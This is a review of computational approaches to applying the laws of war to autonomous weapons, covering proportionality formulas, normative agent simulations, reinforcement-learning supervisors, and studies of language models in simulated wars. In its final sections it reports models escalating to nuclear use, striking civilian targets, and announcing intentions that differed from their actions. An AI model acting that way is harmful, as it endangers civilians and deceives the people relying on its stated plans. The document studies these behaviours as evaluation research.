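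The first half of the system collects facts, lists the possible attacks, predicts their results and scores each result for military advantage ($MA$) and incidental harm to civilians ($IH$). It may use neural networks or other methods that nobody can fully inspect. The second half applies the legal tests. Zurek and colleagues want it to use explicit rules so that an investigator can see afterwards why the system approved an attack.

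Zurek and colleagues mention an enemy high command that meets in a hotel with civilians inside. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the model would handle such a strike. Suppose the bomb would gain 100 points of advantage if the generals are there, which has a probability of 0.8. The expected advantage is then $0.8 \times 100 = 80$. If the bomb is equally likely to kill 16 or 32 civilians, the expected harm is $0.5 \times 16 + 0.5 \times 32 = 24$. The system calculates the same two figures for each alternative:

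| Attack | Expected advantage | Expected harm | Harm divided by advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| bomb the hotel | 80 | 24 | 0.30 |
| fire a small missile into the meeting room | 60 | 6 | 0.10 |
| hit the generals' cars on the road | 60 | 3 | 0.05 |

The commander has asked for at least 50 points of advantage, and somebody has set the limit of proportionality, $p$, at 0.2. The system then applies its tests:

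- **Distinction:** the generals are a military target, so all three attacks pass.
- **Treaties:** no treaty may ban the weapon. All three pass.
- **Proportionality:** $IH/MA \le p$. The bomb fails.
- **Choice of target:** under Article 57(3) of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who can gain a similar advantage from several targets must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The missile fails, because the attack on the road gains as much and harms fewer people.
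- **Minimisation:** the attack must have the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Only the attack on the road passes.
- **The commander's goal:** the attack must gain at least 50 points. All three pass.

Only the attack on the road passes every test. If several had passed, the system would have ranked them by military advantage and left out civilian harm, on the grounds that all of them were lawful.

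Because of how the tests combine, adding an option can also make the system reject an attack it had accepted. Suppose the example had a fourth option, to destroy an empty staff car, with an advantage of 5 and no harm to anyone. Its ratio is zero, so it wins the minimisation test and the attack on the road fails. But the staff car falls far short of the commander's goal, so no option passes every test, and the system reports that no lawful attack can meet the goal. This happens because the system applies each test to the full list of options. The designers could fix it by removing the options that miss the goal before comparing the rest.

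That error would save lives, but the same test can also lead to more deaths, because it minimises the ratio of harm to advantage rather than the harm itself. It would rank an attack that gained 100 points and killed four civilians above the one on the road, which kills three, even though the commander needs only 50 points. Kwik and colleagues use a ratio because the law doesn't require a commander to give up too much advantage to protect civilians. But how much is "too much" is a matter of judgement, and the formula replaces that judgement with a fixed trade-off between harm and advantage.

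The 2023 version contains a more basic slip. It replaces harm with a score for civilian welfare, $Civ$, which falls as harm rises, and prints the proportionality test as

$$ev_{MA} \le p \cdot ev_{Civ}$$

Read literally, this test makes an attack harder to justify the more it achieves. If two attacks kill the same number of civilians, the more useful one could fail while the less useful one passes. Reversing the inequality doesn't help, because killing more civilians would then make an attack easier to justify. The minimisation test in the same paper multiplies the two scores, so both count in the right direction. The proportionality test could do the same and require the product to exceed a minimum. Trying the test on a few scripted strikes would have revealed the mistake.

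Neither paper tests its design on scripted missions. Kwik and colleagues call theirs a position paper and leave full verification to later work. Zurek and colleagues discuss no particular targeting scenario, and they assume that two of the hardest components already exist, the one that lists the possible attacks and the one that recognises unlawful targets. The case for the complete system is therefore an argument about how one could build it. The group did report some experiments in *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), where Zurek, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues describe their work as a formal model with an experimental verification, but this was not a trial of the whole design with real sensors.

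### Weighing deaths against advantage

Critics object that no formula can weigh civilian lives against military advantage, as proportionality requires, because the two have no common unit. In the hotel example, a $p$ of 0.2 means that five points of advantage justify one civilian death. The law provides neither this ratio nor a scale for the points. If an officer scored advantage out of ten instead of a hundred, every ratio of deaths to advantage would be ten times larger, and $p$ would have to change to match.

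Lawyers have raised this objection to software that advises human commanders as well as to autonomous weapons. Taylor Woodcock, whose article the Asser Institute summarised in 2023, concludes that current decision-support systems cannot make the contextual and value-laden judgements that the rule requires. HCSS (2025), a policy note from The Hague, warns that such tools may reduce proportionality to arithmetic and push human judgement aside. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* traces the quantification of war back to Vietnam and adds that an attacker must exhaust all precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. A system that skips those precautions and only calculates a ratio may accept civilian deaths that a change of timing could have prevented.

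Zurek and colleagues accept much of this. They write that every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but that it is less clear how a farmer's death compares with a health worker's, or a museum with a hotel. Two reasonable commanders could disagree about bombing the generals. They point out that human commanders can't explain their exact weightings either, and that the legal test is only whether a reasonable attacker could have reached the same judgement. The scores in their model come from people anyway, either through a formula that someone writes or through examples that people label and a program learns from. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues, 2022) presents a weighting model of this kind and also raises the problem of the reasonable commander, so Woodcock is both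 one of the model's builders and one of the critics.

*Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* argues that AI fits legal thinking about proportionality so easily because that thinking already resembles cost-benefit analysis. If so, the software makes an existing practice explicit, and critics who dislike the result may be objecting to the law itself. That is a reason to examine the practice more closely, but it doesn't show that the numbers are right.

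The objection applies to some tests more than others. Comparing an attack that kills six civilians with one that kills three, when both achieve the same thing, requires no exchange rate between deaths and military advantage. A machine could help a great deal with such comparisons, provided that it can predict the deaths. The proportionality test does require an exchange rate, as does the minimisation test whenever the attacks differ in advantage, so whoever sets the scores largely decides the outcome of these tests. If the road is closed and the bomb is the only option left, the bomb is unlawful with an advantage of 80. If the annotator considers the generals more important and scores the advantage at 120, the ratio falls to 0.20 and the bomb becomes lawful, although the expected deaths remain at 24.

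### Correct rules and wrong facts

Even if everyone accepted the same $p$, the verdict would depend on who is counted as a civilian. In the hotel example, with the bomb scored at 80, the recognition software might mistake some of the guests for bodyguards. If that removed 10 of the 24 expected civilian deaths from the count, the expected harm would be 14, the ratio would be 0.175 and the bomb would pass. The rules would have worked correctly, and the log that Zurek and colleagues want for investigators would show a proportionate attack.

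Arkin's threshold for certainty can guard against this only if the perception software reports its certainty accurately. In an invented village of 1,000 adults, 20 are fighters. A classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly labels 5 per cent of the civilians as fighters. It flags 19 fighters and 49 civilians, so 72 per cent of the people it calls combatants are civilians. If the software reports 95 per cent certainty because that was its accuracy in the laboratory, all 68 people will pass a threshold of 90 per cent. Arkin's team knew that they were relying on accurate recognition in battle and expected engineers to achieve it eventually. The naval ontology has the same weakness in `canIdentify`, which can only be true or false and so cannot represent a vehicle that recognises hospital ships nine times out of ten.

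The law considers what the attacker could reasonably have known, so a mistaken killing isn't always a violation. But the duty to verify the target still applies, and a commander who relied on this classifier in this village would struggle to show that he had met it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping autonomous systems under legal control, notes that states have affirmed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. That settles who is responsible for a wrong input, but a commander still needs a way to find out how often the inputs are wrong.

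Kwik and colleagues suggest that engineers measure the error rates of the sensors and predictions for each intended use, and that lawyers and logicians check the rules. Both checks are necessary, but they could miss failures that arise when the two halves of the system work together. For example, in a village with very few fighters, even a small error rate could mean that many of the people identified as fighters are civilians. A scripted mission could reveal such failures if its script listed both the true facts and the facts the sensors report. The tester would run the rules on the reported facts, judge the result by the true ones, and count the civilians killed in strikes that the rules allowed. In the funeral and convoy missions, the two sets of facts were the same because the drone had identified its targets correctly before the governor started.

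## Simulated and trained agents that can obey or break the rules

Arkin's funeral and convoy missions tested the governor's rules, but they could not show how an agent behaves when it can gain by breaking them. Testing that requires an agent that has its own goals and can either keep or break a rule.

Many programs that researchers call normative agents cannot choose to break a rule. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) reviews belief-desire-intention (BDI) designs, in which a program keeps separate records of its beliefs, its desires and the actions it has committed to. Most of these designs rule out violations inside the agent. The NoA design discards any action that breaks a norm the agent has adopted, so counting a NoA agent's violations is uninformative. NBDI discards desires in the same way. In BOID, a fixed order of priority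 settles every conflict, so the designer decides in advance whether the agent will be selfish or socially responsible.

Other designs leave the violation open. A Nu-BDI agent ranks its plans and takes the one that breaks the norms least. Yan and colleagues also describe agents by Fagundes and others that compare the expected value of complying with that of violating. In its simplest form, such an agent breaks a rule when

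$$g > q \cdot c$$

where $g$ is what it gains by the violation, $q$ is the probability that somebody detects it and $c$ is the cost of the sanction. With a gain of 50 and a sanction of 200, the agent breaks the rule whenever the chance of detection is below one in four. The modeller supplies all three numbers, so a simulation of one such agent only repeats the modeller's arithmetic. It becomes informative when many agents affect one another's gains and risks.

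### Hungry agents and the finder's food

Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi built an early simulation of this kind in *Understanding the Functions of Norms in Social Groups through Simulation* (1995). Agents move about a grid looking for food, which gives them strength. A hungry agent that finds none nearby may attack a neighbour who is eating, and fighting costs strength. The paper compares three kinds of agent. Blind agents attack without restraint, strategic agents attack only eaters who are no stronger than themselves, and normative agents follow a finders-keepers rule that forbids attacking an agent eating its own food.

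The norm-following groups fought much less than the other groups, and had the highest average strength and the smallest differences in strength between members. Strategic restraint was less effective because it protects only the strong.

In *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (1998), Castelfranchi, Conte and Mario Paolucci mixed the populations. The norm-followers then bore the cost of the norm alone, while the others went on attacking them and enjoyed the safety of living among peaceful neighbours. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a meal is worth 20, a fight costs each side 4, and the attacker wins the meal half the time. An attack then brings the attacker $10 - 4 = 6$ on average and costs the eater $10 + 4 = 14$. Let each agent have one meeting while hungry and one while eating, and let $p$ be the share of cheaters in the population. The averages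 are:

- norm-follower: $-14p$
- cheater: $6 - 14p$

The agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by 6 if it cheats, whatever the value of $p$, but if they all cheat, each loses 8, when they would have lost nothing by all following the norm.

Castelfranchi and colleagues restored the balance by letting norm-followers remember cheaters and stop respecting their food. Suppose that a norm-follower recognises a cheater with probability $q$ and then attacks. The norm-follower's average becomes $6pq - 14p$ and the cheater's becomes $6 - 14p - 14(1-p)q$. Following the norm pays at least as well as cheating when

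$$q \ge \frac{6}{14 - 8p}$$

Norm-followers need to recognise about 43 per cent of cheaters if cheaters are very rare, 60 per cent if half the population cheats, and nearly all of them if nearly everyone cheats. An agent that relies on its own bad experiences will reach these rates slowly. In the 1998 simulations, norm-followers who told their neighbours about cheaters gained an advantage over the cheaters.

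The remedy is poorly suited to war. Agents on the grid may attack a cheater for cheating, but the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids reprisals against civilians, so an army may not bomb the enemy's towns in retaliation for the bombing of its own. Soldiers who keep the laws of war while their opponents break them are therefore closer to the norm-followers without a memory. Something other than retaliation in kind, such as punishment by their own side, has to counter the pressure to abandon the rules.

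### Joining an institution to a population

Punishment requires somebody to work out who broke which rule. In the grid simulations, the rule was simple enough to write into each agent, but with a larger set of rules it makes sense to keep the rules separate from the agents. *I-ABM* (Balke, De Vos and Padget, 2013) describes a method for doing this. A formal institution is good for establishing what the rules imply, but searching every state of a system soon becomes unmanageable when there are many decision-makers. An agent-based simulation can easily handle a hundred agents that learn and make random choices, but on its own it cannot check whether the rules are consistent.

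The method divides the work among three components:

- The institution, written in InstAL and translated into answer set programming, holds the rules and computes how each event changes the state.
- The agents, written for a BDI platform called Jason, decide what to do.
- The monitor stands between them. It translates what the agents do into events the institution recognises, stores the resulting state and answers the agents' questions.

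When an agent acts, the monitor gives the solver the current state and that one event. The solver returns a single answer set, which contains the next state and any violations. A long simulation therefore becomes a series of small problems, and the solver never has to enumerate traces that did not happen. An agent can ask the monitor whether it may do something, or what would follow if it did, but it can also act without asking or ignore the answer.

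Balke and colleagues demonstrate the method on contracts. In each round, the simulation matches buyers and sellers at random, and they may agree on a price between 50 and 140, in steps of 10. A contract takes five rounds to complete, and meanwhile a party may receive a better offer. Accepting it breaks the existing contract. The agent weighs the extra profit against the risk of a fine, which it judges from its own past gains and penalties. The institution puts the forbidden contract into effect and records a violation, so a trader without permission can still bind himself. It deletes the broken contract only at the end of the round, so that the monitor can catch both the buyer and the seller if both broke it.

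The monitor detects every violation but can punish only a limited number per round, which it picks at random. Balke and colleagues tried eight levels of fine, from 10 to 200, and seven limits on punishments per round, from 1 to 20. They ran each of the 56 combinations 50 times, with 100 agents and 500 rounds per run.

| Fine | Punishments per round | Cheating in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | any number | no reduction |
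| 25 | 8 | a visible decrease |
| 150 or 200 | 3, 5 or 8 | hardly any |
| any level | 1 or 2 | no large reduction |

No agent could cheat in the first round because none had a contract to break. Cheating then peaked briefly, because no agent had yet been fined, and little changed after about 150 rounds.

The top row needs no simulation. Prices differ by at least 10, so a fine of 10 never exceeds the gain from cheating, even if it is certain. The bottom row is more interesting, because a fine of 200 is more than twice the largest possible gain of 90. If $n$ agents cheat in a round and the monitor can punish $k$ of them, each cheater's expected fine is

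$$f \cdot \min(1, k/n)$$

Suppose 30 agents cheat. With a fine of 200 and one punishment per round, each can expect to pay about 7, which is less than the smallest gain from cheating. With eight punishments, each can expect to pay about 53, and some agents stop. The remaining cheaters are then more likely to be punished, so more of them stop. Once eight or fewer are left, each pays the full 200. By this arithmetic, one punishment per round might keep an honest population honest, since a lone cheater would be caught every time, but it cannot make a dishonest population honest. An army that tolerated abuses early in a war and then began to prosecute a few soldiers severely could have the same problem.

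Balke and colleagues also ran agents that never asked the monitor about the rules. These agents cheated more, possibly because they did not know they were breaking a rule. Separating the agent from the institution lets researchers tell ignorance from defiance, which matters in practice because training addresses ignorance and penalties address defiance.

The Bath war model could replace the contract rules, but only after some repairs. Its events don't include names, so the monitor would detect a murder but couldn't identify whom to punish. Murder also has no consequences in the model, so a soldier-agent that learned from experience would learn to ignore the rule against it.

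### Advisors that an agent may ignore

Balke and colleagues' design uses one monitor that keeps a single record for all agents. *An Agent-based Approach to the Governance of Complex Cyber-Infrastructures* (Mohajeri Parizi, 2024) instead gives each agent its own normative advisor, a separate program that holds a set of rules and tracks duties and permissions. The agent reports events to the advisor, which returns their consequences, such as a new duty to pay. The agent's own plans then determine whether it pays. An agent may have several advisors with conflicting rules, and can add or drop advisors while it runs. A soldier-agent at the bridge could have one advisor for his orders and another for the laws of war.

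An advisor has only the information its agent reports, so agents with the same aims can have different records of who owes what. In Mohajeri Parizi's simulated data market, David expects a final result from Alice as soon as the contract begins. In Alice's record, the duty arises only when Charlie has sent her his part. If Charlie never sends it, David's advisor lists a duty that Alice's advisor does not. Similarly, an enemy might raise a white flag ten minutes before a gunner receives the radio message that, in his own record, starts his duty to cease fire.

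This is realistic, but it makes an agent's own advisor an unreliable source of evidence about the agent's violations. If a drone fired on a clinic and didn't report it, its advisor would record no violation. Mohajeri Parizi suggests adding an authority that has its own advisor and could respond to violations with warnings or expulsion. In a test, the simulator should send information about events directly to the authority's advisor.

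The basic advisor script in the thesis can also mislead testers, because it records an act only if the rules permit it and otherwise informs the agent that the act failed. The underlying rule engine, eFLINT, can record a forbidden act and its effects and report the violation, but this script never passes forbidden acts to it. Mohajeri Parizi notes that the script leaves out features such as violation handling. If someone copied the script into a war simulation without adding those features, unlawful shots would not appear in the record.

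### A drone in four districts

The thesis also describes in full a set of experiments with simulated drones, which build on the targeting model of Zurek and colleagues. In the scenario, the army of a country called Alpha attacks a city whose smart sensors help the defenders. In each of four districts, a drone has to destroy one point in the sensor network. It can choose among three targets and two missiles, which gives six possible attacks. Each attack has scores for military advantage and civilian welfare, and the advisor applies the legal tests to these scores. The drone then chooses the attack with the greatest military advantage among those that pass.

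The table compares the drone's choices with those it would make based on military advantage alone. The right-hand column was calculated by hand from the printed scores, not taken from a run.

| District | Attack chosen with the advisor | Civilian deaths | Deaths if the drone looked only at advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | light missile at a relay station in a field | 2 | 2, 5 or 10 (three attacks tie) |
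| B | none | 0 | 10 |
| C | light missile at a relay station in a field | 2 | 150 |
| D | light missile at a relay station on a roof | 4 | 4, 5 or 10 (three attacks tie) |

In district C, the enemy's president is at the data centre with 50 soldiers, and a heavy missile would kill them all along with 150 civilians. The advisor rejects the attack and the drone destroys a relay station instead, so the rules clearly change what the agent does here.

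In district D, two attacks pass every test. One kills four civilians and five soldiers, and the other kills one civilian and no soldiers. Both complete the drone's task of destroying a relay station. The drone chooses the first, because its preferences among the options the advisor has approved don't depend on civilian deaths. A designer could change this by adding one line to the preferences, without changing the legal tests.

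Mohajeri Parizi considers the results correct even in the controversial cases. However, the runs use the reversed proportionality test that Zurek and colleagues printed in 2023, in which an attack passes if its advantage is no greater than its civilian score times a coefficient $p$. This affects the verdict in district B, where a light missile fired at the relay station on the roof fails because it has an advantage of 0.5 and a civilian score of 0.4. If the same missile killed the same six civilians but had an advantage of only 0.35, it would pass all the tests and the drone would fire.

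The printed code has another error. One version of the advisor multiplies the civilian score by $p$ but then compares the advantage with the original score, so a commander's changes to $p$ would have no effect. The runs could not reveal this because they all set $p$ to 1, which makes the two scores equal. Rerunning one district with a different $p$ would have exposed the error.

The drone's plan allows it to attack only options its advisor has approved. The architecture lets agents defy their advisors, but this experiment doesn't use that feature. It also treats the risk of misidentifying people or missing the target as negligible. The experiment therefore shows that a drone follows its rules when it is designed to obey its advisor and has perfect information. To test disobedience, a researcher could give the drone a plan for attacking without approval, reward it for killing the president,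 and find what sanction is enough to keep it away from the data centre in district C.

### Simulated judgements and a proposal

All the scores in the four districts came from the designers. Mohajeri Parizi concludes that the legal reasoning is the easy part and that the difficulty lies in evaluating the options, and leaves open whether a program could learn to do that. Maathuis, in *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, simulates the evaluation itself. Each agent estimates the military advantage $MA$ of an action from the importance of its objectives and the chance of achieving them. It estimates the collateral damage $CD$ from the possible harms and their probabilities. It then applies two thresholds:

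- proportional if $MA \ge \alpha \cdot CD$
- disproportional if $CD > \beta \cdot MA$

Every attack meets exactly one of the two conditions only if $\alpha\beta = 1$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, an attack with an advantage of 8 and damage of 10 is neither proportional nor disproportional. If both thresholds are 0.5, an attack with an advantage of 10 and damage of 10 is both. It might be sensible to refer attacks that meet neither condition to a human lawyer, but the model has only two verdicts.

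Maathuis ran the model with 1,000 agents on 1,000 scenarios that varied in injuries, deaths, destruction and military advantage. The agents judged 630 engagements proportional and 370 disproportional, and no run failed. Maathuis concludes that the model can systematically distinguish acceptable from excessive engagements, but the results show only that the program sorts its inputs. The 63 per cent judged proportional depends on the thresholds and the mix of scenarios, and including more attacks on empty buildings would raise it. Testing whether the agents sort the scenarios correctly would require giving the same scenarios to experienced military lawyers and comparing the answers, and Maathuis reports no such comparison.

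These agents also have no opportunity to misbehave, since each delivers a judgement and nobody then decides whether to attack. Maathuis describes a 2004 study that comes closer to testing conduct, in which Brooks and colleagues used a US Air Force simulation to run two scenarios under different rules of engagement. They included crowd movements and people's attitudes to the military, and found a trade-off between mission success and collateral damage. Changing the rules and observing what happens to civilians is a more useful experiment than counting judgements, provided that the simulated soldiers respond to the rules as real ones would.

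In *The protection of the natural environment in armed conflicts and agent-based modelling*, Qandeel (2023) proposes a simulation of environmental harm but does not build it. The agents would represent commanders, fighters, civilians, machines and the natural environment. Lawyers would translate the relevant rules into logic, and some commanders would be free to ignore them. The simulation could be run before or after an attack to compare the damage when commanders follow the rules with the damage when they do not. Qandeel argues that using such a tool could count as a precaution, since the law requires those who plan attacks to take all feasible steps to minimise damage to the environment, even where the science is uncertain.

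How those rules are drafted would decide many of the results. The first Additional Protocol forbids methods of war that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage, and an attack must meet all three conditions to fall under the ban. A separate treaty on using environmental modification as a weapon requires only one of its three conditions. Qandeel suggests modellers could take their thresholds from the negotiations on that treaty, where "widespread" meant several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" meant months or a season. But the Protocol's drafters generally took "long-term" to mean decades. Suppose an attack seriously damages 400 square kilometres of forest, which takes five years to recover. A simulation would report a violation under the shorter threshold but not under the longer one.

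### Learning to leave the ghosts alone

The agents so far follow decision rules that somebody wrote. In reinforcement learning, a program works out its own behaviour from rewards. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each action it receives a reward $r$, arrives in a new state $s'$ and corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

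Here $\eta$ sets how fast the agent learns and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. After enough games, the agent plays well by taking the action with the highest estimate. Because it learned this behavior without being told how to behave, nobody can tell from its program whether it will keep a rule.

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Emery Neufeld and colleagues tested a way of imposing rules on such an agent. They used the arcade game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. After swallowing a special pellet, Pac-Man can earn points for a while by eating the ghosts. The researchers forbade a "vegan" Pac-Man to eat any ghosts and a "vegetarian" one to eat the blue ghost. Because breaking either rule earns points, the game is a fairer test than one in which the agent loses nothing by complying.

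The rule cannot simply delete an action called "eat", because the game has no such action. Pac-Man can only move, and moving into a square with a vulnerable ghost counts as eating it. The supervisor therefore needs counts-as rules, like the war model. At each step it translates the state of the game and the norms into a logic that allows for exceptions, and a theorem prover works out which moves comply. If $C(s)$ is the set of compliant moves, Pac-Man takes

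$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in C(s)} Q(s,a)$$

which is the best move among those the rules allow.

The supervisor prevented most of the ghost-eating without retraining, but not all of it. The Pac-Man agent's estimates didn't change, so it still assigns high value to squares near vulnerable ghosts, which led to points in training. It may therefore keep approaching ghosts it isn't allowed to eat, and a tester should log the moves the supervisor blocks as well as the violations.

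In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Neufeld moved the supervisor into the training. The agent receives a punishment whenever the theorem prover finds a violation, and it learns to estimate punishments separately from points. If the designer instead subtracted 100 points for eating a ghost worth 200, the agent would still eat it for the net gain. An agent that has only learned to avoid punishment relies on estimates from its training, which may be useless in a maze it has never seen. A supervisor can still check each move there, as long as it can recognise the ghosts.

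### When every compliant move is closed

Pac-Man sometimes breaks the rule because he has no compliant move left. He may enter a dead end for the food and be followed in by a vulnerable ghost, so that the only way out is through the ghost. Even waiting breaks the rule if the ghost walks into him. The set $C(s)$ is then empty, and Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor allows the moves that violate the norms least, much as a Nu-BDI agent does with its plans.

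The mistake happened several moves earlier, when he entered the dead end and every rule still permitted it. A check of single moves cannot prevent this. The designer has to work backwards from the trap:

1. Mark as unsafe every state in which all available moves break a rule.
2. Mark as unsafe every state from which no compliant move is certain to avoid the states already marked, whatever the other agents do.
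3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.
4. Allow only compliant moves that cannot lead to a marked state.

A weapon can face this problem only after it has fired, since until then it can comply with a ban on shooting by holding its fire. Suppose a drone is about to launch a guided missile at an empty bridge, and it can send the missile over open fields or over a village. If a bus drives onto the bridge during the flight, the missile must still hit something. The drone can steer it into the ground if it is over the fields, but over the village it can only choose between the bus and the houses. The procedure first marks the state with the missile over the village and the bus on the bridge. It then marks the state with the missile over the village and no bus yet, because a bus may come. It therefore removes the launch over the village from the list of allowed actions, although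 a check at the moment of launch would have approved it.

Duties to act can also rule out the remaining options. The soldier at the bridge who had orders to fire before nightfall could not comply with both sets of rules by doing nothing. A drone required to protect a convoy would be in the same position if it could stop the attackers only by firing into a crowd.

If the designer insists on certainty, the backward procedure marks every launch as unsafe and the drone never fires, because a bus could appear in the last half-second, when even a missile over open fields can no longer turn away. In practice the designer has to accept some small probability of being trapped. That probability depends on how often buses cross the bridge, and no set of rules contains that figure.

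### Where the motives come from

An unrealistic assumption about motives would make an army of simulated soldiers look safer than it is, just as an unrealistic assumption about traffic would for the missile. The contract agents cheat for profit and respond to fines, but soldiers may kill prisoners out of revenge, fear or loyalty to their comrades, and a higher fine might have no effect on them. A modeller can add revenge to the program but must then decide how strong it is, and that choice will affect the number of simulated murders.

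Qandeel distinguishes verification, which establishes that the program does what its designers intended, from validation, which establishes that the model represents its subject well. A very simple model offers little insight, while one that includes psychology, terrain and chains of command may be too complex for anybody to validate. Balke and colleagues varied the fines and the number of punishments thoroughly, but all 2,800 runs share the same assumption about how agents weigh profit against risk, and repeating a run 50 times only averages out random variation. To validate such a model for war, researchers would have to set its parameters from one body of evidence, such as the disciplinary records of one campaign, and then see whether it predicts the violations in another campaign.

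Trained agents have an advantage over simulated soldiers because testers don't have to guess their motives. A simulated soldier is based on a theory of how people behave, whereas the program that plays Pac-Man is the agent itself. A tester could likewise run an actual drone's control software in a simulator. But the simulated streets, sensors and people may not resemble the real ones closely enough for the software to make the same choices. An agent trained on rewards may depend on details that its designers never noticed. For example, if the simulator removes a target from the map as soon as the drone hits it, the drone may learn to stop firing when the target disappears. In a real street, where the wreck stays and people run towards it to help, the drone might fire again.

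## Language-model agents in simulated wars

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It becomes an agent when researchers describe a situation to it, ask it to choose an action and then tell it what happened. Testers can run the software itself, as they can with the Pac-Man program. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American defence contracts involving such models, including one for Thunderforge, a planning system meant to draft operations and play them out in simulated war games.

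A common design for testing these agents dates from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. One model plays several invented countries, which pick actions from a menu, and another model describes the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models in that study escalated at first, and most of them occasionally jumped to violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 newer models in 2025. Both studies measured how far a country moves towards greater violence, not whether it breaks a rule.

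### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved simultaneously each turn. Each model assessed the crisis, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

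The models could choose options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option by severity, without showing the models the scores, and recorded the highest level each side reached.

| Level reached at least once | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuclear alerts and posturing | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
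| threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played a side 14 times, counting its game against itself twice, so 7 per cent is a single case. GPT-5.2's two strategic wars were accidents. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, and it did so both times after GPT-5.2 had picked something slightly less extreme. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the gap.

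These figures don't count breaches of the laws of war. A country that answers an invasion with its whole army has escalated but may have broken no rule. Shooting two prisoners is a war crime even if it hardly escalates the conflict. The law is unsettled even on nuclear use. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

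The same goes for deception, which Payne measured by comparing announcements with actions. The laws of war allow an army to mislead its enemy about its plans, but not to fake a surrender. In one game GPT-5.2 described its nuclear campaign as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". The escalation score doesn't depend on whether that was true, though a legal judgment would. If it was true, the campaign might satisfy the duty of distinction, and a lawyer would then ask about proportionality.

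### Counting strikes on civilians

Drinkall adapted Rivera and colleagues' design to count how often models choose unlawful targets. Six invented nations, all played by the same model, fight an air war for 14 turns, and each takes three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Half of the 30 are strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets. The civilian targets are a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Choosing any of them counts as a breach of distinction.

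Each model played 30 runs, ten in each of three regions, for a total of 90.

| | Meta's LLaMA-3.1 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Google's Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | two thirds | about a third | a sixth |
| Civilian strikes per run (95% interval) | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5 to strike civilians at least once. The data don't show a clear difference between those two, and region had little effect on civilian strikes. With only thirty runs, the usual confidence interval for Gemini-2.5's true breach rate runs from about 7 to 34 per cent.

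The models differed mainly in how often a run contained any civilian strikes, and much less in how many strikes those runs contained. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90 strikes per run, but all 27 of its strikes occurred in five runs, an average of more than five in each. LLaMA-3.1 also averaged about five in the runs that had any. A designer who wanted to reduce the total would do best to study the first strike in each run.

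Six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 choices per run. If they chose from the menu at random, they would strike civilians 42 times on average. Even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided civilian targets, but its rate of about one unlawful strike per 70 actions would be intolerable in a real air force.

This method is weak because the menu fixes each target's legal status in advance. A commercial airport becomes a military objective if enemy fighters operate from it and destroying it would give a definite military advantage. Bombing a power station that contributes nothing to the war is unlawful because the station is a civilian object, but the tally would record a dual-use strike. Drinkall points out that the law has no dual-use category. The method also cannot detect a disproportionate attack on an airbase, because the simulation assigns no civilian casualties to strikes on military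 targets.

Drinkall gives each of the other strikes a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks of the same kind. A strike on a bridge scores 5 and one on a hospital 210. The average score rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Because the score depends only on the kind of target, the rise means that the models moved towards deadlier kinds of target, but it doesn't show that they took less care over how they attacked.

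### Scoring battle plans with a legal checklist

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own plans. (This is not the Li who wrote the Bath thesis on conflicting rules.) They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, disguised the names and asked nine models to act as commander. Experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, and three language models used these to judge the plans, deciding legal questions by majority vote. A model's compliance score is the share of the scenarios' legal constraints that its plans respected.

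| Type of model | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0–92.0% |
| three large models with openly available weights | 75.6–82.2% |
| three small models that can run on a laptop | 31.0–38.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them.

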